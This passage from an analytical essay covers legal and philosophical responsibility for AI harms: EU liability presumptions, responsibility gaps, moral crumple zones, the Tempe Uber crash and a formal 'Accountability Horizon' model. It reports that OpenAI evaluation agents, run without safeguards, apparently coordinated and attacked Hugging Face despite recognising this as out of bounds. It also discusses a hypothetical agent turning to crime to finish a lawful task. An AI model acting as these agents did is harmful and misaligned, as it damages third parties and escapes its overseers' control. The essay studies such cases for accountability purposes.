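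The restart on 7 July is a but-for cause of this attack, because it was only after the restart that OpenAI launched the agents that carried it out. Whether the advice of 27 June also made a difference depends on which better decision one compares it with. Stopping that run would have stopped its agents, but the July agents did not depend on their messages, which OpenAI had wiped on 6 July. If the alert had led someone to work out what the agents were doing and why, OpenAI might not have restarted under similar conditions. Events in May might have mattered more, since OpenAI reports that the research model was in training while the unintended message board and internet access existed.

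Another possible cause is the decision to run the tests without safeguards. METR thinks OpenAI's usual filters for dangerous cyber activity would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it had no mandate to examine this. But the tests were meant to show what the models could do without those filters, so leaving them on would have defeated the purpose.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. As with the UBS warning, it would be fairer to judge the on-call staff by what they knew on 27 June, including how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

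### What EU law presumes when proof fails

These investigators had OpenAI's cooperation and used about $400,000 worth of computing. An ordinary person injured by an AI product has neither, but in most civil claims they have to prove what caused the harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, keeps that rule but makes it easier to satisfy. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, and courts in some countries may still order companies to hand over evidence more readily than courts in others.

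Suppose an overdose from a new insulin pump harms a patient in 2027, after the pump's AI proposed the dose and a nurse approved it. Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the evidence is a log of several million lines, for example, the court can also require the manufacturer to present it in a form that people can understand.

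Under Article 10, the court presumes that the pump was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence. It also presumes a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

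A further presumption covers products too complex to explain. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving his case even with the disclosed evidence, he only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the pump worked as designed and the nurse had entered the wrong weight.

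If a defect and the nurse's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation under Article 13, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The manufacturer therefore owes the victim just as much when a human reviewer misses the error.

Disclosure doesn't help if the manufacturer never kept a log. The Directive's recitals partly address this problem, because a product without legally required logging can count as breaking a safety rule. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

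The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it and the model behind most of the attack was never on the market. It also would not cover the benefits claimant's lost income, because it compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial loss.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI's output had led to the damage, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claimants who allege negligence have to rely on national rules of proof.

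The proposal would have done little for the benefits claimant anyway, because it was not meant for cases in which an AI only advises the person who makes the decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop. They also cite critics who thought the proposal protected trade secrets better than it protected claimants and left causation very hard to prove.

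A presumption settles who bears the loss when neither side can prove what happened. If the insulin pump's manufacturer cannot rebut it, the patient receives compensation, but nobody has found the fault, and other patients may be wearing the same pump. The rule gives the manufacturer a reason to keep good records and look for the fault, because it needs evidence to rebut the presumption. But it may prefer to pay if investigating would cost more than the claim. OpenAI could likewise compensate Hugging Face in full without learning why agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds still joined it. It would need to know that before training another model to be as persistent.

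## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

Even when investigators know what caused a harm, it may be unclear whether anyone deserves blame for it. If a forged medical letter leads the benefits officer to sign a wrong decision, she helps cause the harm, but the forger is at fault. If the AI system instead misreads a genuine letter in a way that nobody expected, some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to blame.

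### The responsibility gap argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that the user of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, unless the fire started because the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is at fault. The user has control because he can know what to expect, either by reading the manual or, for a candle, from common knowledge.

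A machine that learns while people use it upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The lift isn't broken, since a system that learns this way has to make some errors. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

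The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what led to it and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. For some of what learning machines do, no programmer, manufacturer or user has enough of either.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm that learning machines cause, nobody deserves blame.

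Matthias argues for the first two premises and takes the third for granted. He doesn't expect supervisors to help, because he thinks nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. He considers having an expert confirm every diagnosis made by a program that detects lung cancer, but objects that clinics would use the program precisely where they have no expert. That objection doesn't apply to the many systems that work alongside experts, although an expert with one minute per case may add little control.

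Many AI systems now in use stop learning before their release, so they are not learning machines in Matthias's sense. The people who supervise them can still have trouble predicting what they will do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system can be just as hard to predict if it is opaque or if many people and programs contribute to it.

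### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. It identified them correctly and its orders were clear, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried here. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, because they built a system that makes its own decisions, or the officer who sent it, because he could not control what it would decide. Sparrow adds that nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the problem.

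Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its moral and legal rules. Sparrow concludes instead that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. This requirement allows for occasional accidents that are nobody's fault, but rules out weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until battles become so fast that relying on a human is a disadvantage.

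Sparrow's case requires a machine that is autonomous enough to decide in the officer's place but not enough to deserve blame itself. He accepts this and expects even very advanced AI to fall between the two. But if the machine isn't an agent, the officer has used a weapon she knew to be unpredictable, and armies already blame officers who fire into a town without knowing what they will hit.

### Deploying the system was a choice

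People often deserve blame for things they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake fast enough, but he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because the blame traces back to an earlier choice the person controlled. A company that sells a system it cannot fully predict also makes a choice, and it knows the system will sometimes go wrong.

Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might deserve blame for selling it without proper warnings. But he calls this a different point, since selling a risky lift is not the same as making the executive miss his meeting. This answer is weak, because the drunk driver didn't foresee which pedestrian he would hit either, and that doesn't excuse him.

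The decision to use an AI system may have been right even if the system later makes a harmful mistake. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system thoroughly, finds that it misses fewer cancers than the hospital's doctors do, and explains the system's limits to patients. The system then misses a cancer that a doctor would have found. Any blame would have to be for the decision to use the system, but the hospital should make the same decision again on the same evidence.

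Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody deserves blame in cases like this. They compare them to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. They argue that what matters is reducing the overall risk and keeping the risk to each person as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. The objection is fair, but it makes the gap look less permanent, because once a standard of care exists, someone who falls short of it is at fault.

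Tracing also turns some apparently new cases into ordinary questions about negligence. For example, blame for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might trace back to the company's decision to restart its evaluations on 7 July. That depends on what the staff should have understood by then about the agents' earlier messages.

Tracing is least helpful if the earlier choice was innocent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that receives a lawful task, turns to crime to complete it and hires people through a freelance platform for the physical work. The workers may not know they are contributing to a crime. The user asked for nothing illegal, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind in law. Krook would convict users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, which is a legal form of tracing. A user who did not do this and had no reason to expect a crime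 seems blameless.

The military replies to Sparrow have the same limit. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon, since armies already divide responsibility among ranks. But commanders usually deserve blame for a subordinate's crime because they ordered it or should have prevented it, and blaming them for failing to prevent it again requires some foresight.

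Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, avoid that requirement by having someone agree in advance to take responsibility in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This would ensure that somebody has to answer for the weapon. It is harder to see how the agreement could make that person blameworthy, because promising to pay for a harm or resign over it doesn't mean she did anything wrong.

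### Holding the machine responsible

Some critics also dispute the premise that a machine cannot deserve blame. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice in which people may attribute an action to someone, ask for the reasons behind it or impose consequences, and he thinks this practice can extend to new technology.

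People can correct, retrain or switch off a machine that causes harm without thinking it deserves blame, just as they can repair or switch off a faulty boiler. Tigard's view is more persuasive as a reminder that there are other ways to respond to harm than blaming someone.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set aside the question of what an AI really is and ask which duties it would be useful to give it. They draw on maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims, though nobody believes that ships are conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest a similar status for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died, so that a court could seize its money or shut it down.

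This would give victims someone, or something, to sue, but it would not tell the families of the dead soldiers who was responsible for the deaths and why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. It might also tempt owners to leave an agent with little money and let it bear the liability, unless the owners remained liable too.

### Would a gap matter?

In a 2022 article on AI, Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem, even if there is one. People who worry about gaps usually point to bad consequences or, like Sparrow, to the rules of just war. Königs finds neither concern convincing.

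Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that developers who can always excuse themselves will have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. They also fear that people who feel wronged may look for a scapegoat because they have no legitimate target for their anger. The law could deal with much of the first two problems by making companies pay whether or not they were at fault. The third is harder to solve, because a payment without any admission of wrongdoing may leave the victims as angry as before.

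Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice every option wrongs somebody, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare a person the guilt. But if a housing office uses a machine to decide which of two families gets its only emergency flat, somebody still has to decide how the machine ranks families, and that person has made the tragic choice in advance, without having to meet either family.

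Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the debate should focus on control gaps rather than responsibility gaps. In their view, when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame, so none is missing, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly at fault. A careful human driver controls her car in a way that responds to reasons, such as a child near the kerb. A machine that replaces her has to behave about as safely, even if it understands nothing. There is a control gap if the machine falls short of this and its risks are higher than is morally acceptable.

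The main advantage of this view is that engineers can look for and close a control gap before anyone gets hurt, whereas a responsibility gap becomes apparent only after a harm. Its weakness is that applying the phrase "morally acceptable" requires deciding how much risk people may impose on others. The view also offers little to a victim who believes that a harm was wrong and is told that no one is to blame.

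### Four gaps

Most of this debate is about who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the gap in blame is only one of at least four responsibility gaps, which have different causes. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the benefits agency.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | A refusal is wrong, but the officer, the agency and the provider each have a good excuse |
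| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | The officer cannot tell a colleague why she agreed with the system |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | The agency cannot explain a refusal because the provider keeps the method secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | The provider's engineers assume that harm to claimants is the agency's concern |

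Not all of these gaps come from machines that learn. Large organisations have long had what political scientists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no individual seems responsible for it. Automation can make this worse. Caseworkers in public agencies used to have considerable discretion and to meet the people whose cases they decided. Much of that discretion has moved to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American benefits systems whose private contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

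A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If a fund compensates every claimant who was wrongly refused, the agency still can't explain the refusals. If the provider publishes its method, its engineers may still think that harm to claimants is someone else's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing the technology and the organisation around it together to achieve meaningful human control.

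### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open while a control room light suggested it was closed. The operators made serious mistakes, but their instruments were misleading. Green has the same concern about the people who oversee government algorithms.

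The two problems can occur together. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, people who want to blame someone may choose whoever was closest to the controls. The benefits officer is in this position because she signs every refusal, while the provider may not be named in any of them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the car's behaviour, take over if necessary, and mark events of interest for its engineers on a screen. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

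The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then suppressed hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid false alarms. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's setup disabled while Uber's software was driving.

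The Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to relax when the automation worked well. Uber could have checked recordings from inside its cars to see whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely did. The Board attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it identified were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

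Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that he had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked at the road and braked, and she knew that this was her job. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people could be expected to do badly, based on decades of research, and then failed to check how she did it. Both were at fault, but the criminal courts punished only her, which fits Elish's description of a company whose operator takes the blame.

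The crash is also poor evidence for a responsibility gap, since the Board easily identified people who should have acted differently. It is a better example of a control gap. The software lacked a careful driver's basic precaution of allowing for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks, and Uber's engineers could have discovered this before anyone died.

### How supervisors see their own responsibility

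*Don't blame me* tested whether having fewer options makes people feel less responsible. Its 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the final video, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one.

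Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with only one available action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash than those in every other group. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. The study concludes that designers can remove bad options without weakening the supervisor's sense of responsibility, as long as the supervisor still has a meaningful choice.

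But nobody had a meaningful choice in the final video. People with six available actions had no more power to save the drone than people with one, yet they felt more responsible for losing it. Perhaps the appearance of a choice was enough to make them feel this way, or perhaps nine earlier rounds of choosing had made them feel in charge. The study warns that designers may be tempted to offer sham choices. Its results suggest that this could work, and that an operator in a moral crumple zone might sincerely accept the blame.

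Only the group with one available action, where the human contributed least, made better decisions than the others. That result was almost guaranteed, because the action was the right one until the final video.

The findings about the AI itself are less clear. According to the abstract, people's views of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the results include a statistically significant difference. The statements also don't separate moral from causal responsibility, so a participant who agreed that "the system was responsible for the crash" may have meant only that it caused the crash.

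### Nobody responsible, or several people

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a person as responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A gap, where nobody meets this condition, is a different fault from diffusion, where more than one person does. Diffusion lets those people blame each other or wait for someone else to act.

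*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories on a river where 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory dumps 10 kilograms, either could have saved the fish by holding back, so responsibility is diffuse. If each dumps 20 kilograms and they decide at the same time, neither could have saved the fish alone, so there is a responsibility gap.

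The same applies when the benefits agency's two officers and its AI system all vote at once to refuse a valid claim. If a refusal needs all three votes, responsibility is diffuse between the officers. If it needs only two, there is a responsibility gap, even if both officers had read the file and knew that the refusal was wrong. The voting rule can create this gap even if the AI system doesn't learn or behave unpredictably.

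The gap can be smaller if the officers vote in turn. Suppose two votes are enough to decide a claim and the AI has already proposed a refusal. If the first officer votes to grant the claim, the second knows that her vote will decide it, and she alone is responsible if she refuses. If the first officer votes to refuse, the second can no longer change the result, and the gap remains. But the first officer is responsible for the gap, because she could have left the decision to the second by voting to grant the claim. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility.

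They extend the idea to further levels and prove that if n participants each act once, in a fixed order, at least one of them is responsible at some level up to n for any bad outcome they could have avoided together. An agency that wants to be able to name a responsible person should therefore pay attention to the order in which people decide. Checking a large process is difficult, though, and probably no method does it efficiently in every case.

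These definitions leave out what people knew and whether they acted reasonably. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. By their definition the uncle is responsible, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. The lorry driver isn't, because once the uncle braked, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. Most people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely, but he made that choice before the light turned yellow, which is when the model begins. If an inquiry into the Tempe crash considered only the last 5.6 seconds before impact, it would likewise find only one person at Uber who could still have prevented the crash.

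## Accountability without control or understanding

Even if nobody deserves blame for a wrong refusal, the claimant who lost his home may still want someone to explain the decision, correct it and compensate him. Older institutions provide parts of this without finding anyone at fault. A minister answers for what civil servants do even if she has never met them, and a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by its product even if it made the product carefully. A supervisor who neither controls nor understands an AI system might be accountable for it in a similar way.

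### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as the benefits agency, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be informal. In many countries an ombudsman gets people redress without the power to punish anyone. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. If the provider publishes its code but no particular body can question it about the code, it has not accounted to anyone. Control also differs from accountability, since an order or a budget limit directs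 an agency's conduct without requiring it to explain anything.

The parts of this relationship differ in what they require.

| Part | Must the actor have caused the harm? | Must someone understand the AI's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining and justifying | No, a position can create the duty | No, the actor explains its own conduct |
| Questioning | No | No, but the forum needs records it can follow |
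| Judgement | Only if the forum is deciding who was responsible for a harm | Only if the actor owes reasons for the particular decision |
| Consequences | Usually for compensation or punishment, but not for a minister's resignation | No |

The officer can tell an appeal body that she read the doctor's letter and followed the system because it is usually right. This explains her conduct but not the reason for the refusal. Public bodies often have a legal duty to give reasons, and "the system proposed it" is hardly a reason. An appeal body could then overturn the refusal even though nobody had shown it was wrong.

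*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who wrote in 2015 that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". This is true of most inquiries after a disaster. But an auditor can also criticise an agency for never testing its system, even if the system has not yet harmed anyone.

A forum that faces a large organisation also has to choose whom to question. Bovens describes four options: the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for his or her own part. He considers the last the fairest because it judges people by what they contributed. It also requires the most evidence about causes, which may not exist when hundreds of AI agents and dozens of employees were involved. Questioning the organisation itself avoids the need to establish what each individual contributed.

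Questioning the AI system itself is less promising. *No One to Blame* (2026), which quotes AI practitioners on why accountability fails, calls accountability "conceptually incomplete" when it targets an AI agent that cannot understand or experience consequences. Leibo and colleagues think a community could still sanction an agent if it were "addressable", that is, if people could identify it, contact it and make it face consequences, perhaps through an official register. But a forum would have no more reason to trust the agent's explanation than any other fluent account a language model gives of itself.

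### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a person or company has to compensate a victim even after taking every reasonable precaution. The victim still has to show that the activity or product caused the harm, though a legal presumption sometimes helps.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems with dogs. The law treats both as objects, so neither can owe anyone compensation. Holding a dog's owner liable seems fair because he should know that dogs can bite and how to prevent it. The comparison is weaker when an AI system causes harm that its owner could not predict.

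The common law, however, already has a stricter rule for wild animals. Traditionally, a dog's keeper was liable without fault only if he knew the dog was dangerous, whereas a tiger's keeper was liable regardless of what he knew. A legislature could apply the wild-animal rule to some AI agents, so that their unpredictability would be a reason for liability rather than an excuse.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) favours strict liability for harms to which many people contribute. If courts treat such harms as unfortunate accidents, the victims bear the cost. Strict liability moves that cost to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives them a reason to be careful.

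Suppose each wrong refusal costs a claimant €8,000, and a check that costs €50,000 a year would prevent ten of them annually. An agency that must pay for every wrong refusal saves €30,000 a year by adding the check. If it were liable only for carelessness, it might skip the check and hope that no court would object. The strictly liable agency doesn't need to know why its system makes mistakes, only how often it makes them and what each one costs. But it has no financial reason to prevent an error if prevention costs more than €8,000, or to find out why that error happened.

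The incentive also depends on who has to pay. If the law made the officer liable, it would put pressure on someone who has little time for each claim and no power to change the system. A small provider held liable might go bankrupt before paying the claimants, unless the law required it to carry insurance.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the officer carelessly signs a bad refusal, the agency may have to pay for her mistake. But if she took reasonable care and the system made the error, she has committed no wrong, and the law treats the system as an object that cannot commit one. The agency is then not vicariously liable, unless a court treats the system's output as an employee's work. Vicarious liability therefore does not cover the cases where philosophers expect a responsibility gap.

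*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* also distinguishes liability from accountability, which it regards as a moral relationship between people. For example, an insurer can pay a claimant without anyone at the agency speaking to him.

### Ministers who answer for their departments

Ministerial responsibility, by contrast, makes a minister who may have had no part in the decision answer questions in public, but the victims may receive nothing. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the person at the top takes the blame from outsiders and then questions subordinates internally.

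In January 2021, the whole Dutch cabinet resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many cabinet members had nothing to do with childcare benefits. The tax authority had used a self-learning program to select applications for checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the civil servants who reviewed them received no information about why the program had given the applications high risk scores.

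By resigning, the government publicly accepted that the state had done wrong. But an election was due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office after it. The resignation did not compensate the parents or explain to them why the program had selected their applications. A parliamentary inquiry the previous month had done more to establish what went wrong.

Bovens notes that punishing a superior or a whole group can be unfair, because the penalty may have little to do with what each person did. Ministers accept the risk of losing their post when they take office, so that penalty is easier to justify than a prison sentence. The same reasoning would justify the resignation of a company's chief executive over an AI agent she could not have controlled, but not a criminal conviction.

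### Answering for bad luck

Victims can receive compensation and see a minister resign without anyone giving them an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener gives the explanation priority. He calls a person morally answerable if others can reasonably ask her to justify what she did. He argues that she is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this "strict" because she doesn't have to be at fault.

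Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Most people would be appalled if he said the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. This answer can be short, and he can avoid blame by showing that he was careful. A strictly liable manufacturer would have to pay even if it showed that it had been careful.

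Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Someone who cannot keep a promise still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as keeping it later or apologising. The driver was obliged to guard against hitting pedestrians. Now that he has hit one, the next best thing includes answering to the parents, because refusing would show them disrespect. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

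The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. In an earlier article, *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener responds to the objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. Shoemaker is right that the driver has no reasons to give for hitting the child, but the driver does have reasons for how he drove, and the parents may want to hear them.

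Kiener concludes that AI leads to too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits his car with fuel-efficient tyres that have less grip. A brief gap in the fog makes the car accelerate, and it skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, though whoever contributed more may have a stronger duty to do so. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the same crash, but never came into operation, does not have to answer for it.

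At the benefits agency, the officer, her managers and the provider's engineers could all be answerable for the same wrong refusal. None of them could avoid answering to the claimant by blaming the others, which gives the officer some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. An officer who signs everything has a share of 0 in the outcome on Douer and Meyer's measure, but she is still answerable because the refusal needed her signature and she had a duty to check it.

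But the claimant might hear many sincere answers and still not learn why the system misread the doctor's letter. Kiener accepts this because he distinguishes answering for a harm from explaining it in detail. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply this idea to people who deploy AI agents. These people are answerable because they had a chance to take precautions beforehand, and they can explain those precautions even if they cannot explain the agent's choice.

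### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April, claim to prove that assigning responsibility to individuals becomes impossible once AI agents are autonomous enough. Their model is a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. For each type of outcome, every member receives a share of the responsibility, and the shares have to satisfy four axioms:

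- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The result also depends on how autonomous the AI agents are. An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. This is a ratio of entropies, like the one in Douer and Meyer's measure. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two to get "compound autonomy", so an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.9 has a compound autonomy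 of 0.72.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents form a feedback loop. The officer and the system form one if the system adapts its next proposals to her decisions. Let |C_min| be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop of this kind. The proof then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so nobody else can have a share in them.
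2. Because the AI agents are partly unpredictable, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the foreseeability bound, each share is at most 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

This threshold is the Accountability Horizon. For the officer and one AI system, it is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the system's compound autonomy is 0.72, each can have at most 28% of the responsibility, which leaves 44% unassigned. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In one of the preprint's invented examples, a group of traders and trading agents is just below this threshold, at 0.621. When the agents become more autonomous and Λ reaches 0.70, 10% of the responsibility is left unassigned. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, a group without such a loop can always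 satisfy the axioms, however autonomous its AI agents are.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, each with five people and five AI agents. Responsibility remained unassigned in every group with a loop above the threshold and in none below it. But the program calculated the unassigned share with the same formula that defines the threshold, so this result was almost guaranteed. They say the tests check only whether the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real deployment.

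### Which assumptions carry the result

The foreseeability bound and completeness can conflict even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. The chance that the shot would kill was one in six, so the bound limits the man's share of responsibility to 1/6. Nobody else caused the death, so five-sixths of the responsibility remains unassigned, although the man is plainly fully responsible.

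The conflict also arises in any group with more types of outcome than members, whether or not the group includes an AI or a feedback loop. In a group of three, each member's probabilities for all the possible types of outcome add up to 1, so the group's total is 3. If there are more than three types, the group's combined probability for at least one of them must be below 1, and the shares for that type cannot be complete.

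Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that the axioms can always be satisfied below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. This undermines the claim, because they base the assumption on the NESS test for causes, which doesn't involve probabilities.

The second step of the proof is also doubtful. An outcome can be likely even if people cannot predict the actions that lead to it. A supervisor may have no idea what a reckless group of trading agents will buy next but be 95% sure that they will lose money. Tibebu and Shemtaga show at most that a supervisor's information about the agents is limited, and it doesn't follow that the probability of the outcome is low.

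The first step treats the AI system's design as given, so the provider, the company that built and released the system, can count as having no causal effect on the outcome. Most arguments about responsibility for AI concern the provider's decisions about design and release.

Under the model, an agency could also get below the threshold by making the loop larger, even though involving more people usually makes it harder to find someone who will answer. At a compound autonomy of 0.72, each member can hold at most 0.28 of the responsibility. A loop of two therefore leaves some of it unassigned, while a loop of four, which can hold up to 1.12, can assign all of it. The members can also be AI agents. In a loop of one officer and three agents, the officer would hold at most 0.28 and the agents would hold the rest. All the responsibility would be assigned, but a claimant could question only the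 officer.

Tibebu and Shemtaga add that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because in the model an agent's epistemic autonomy falls when a tool helps a supervisor understand what the agent believes.

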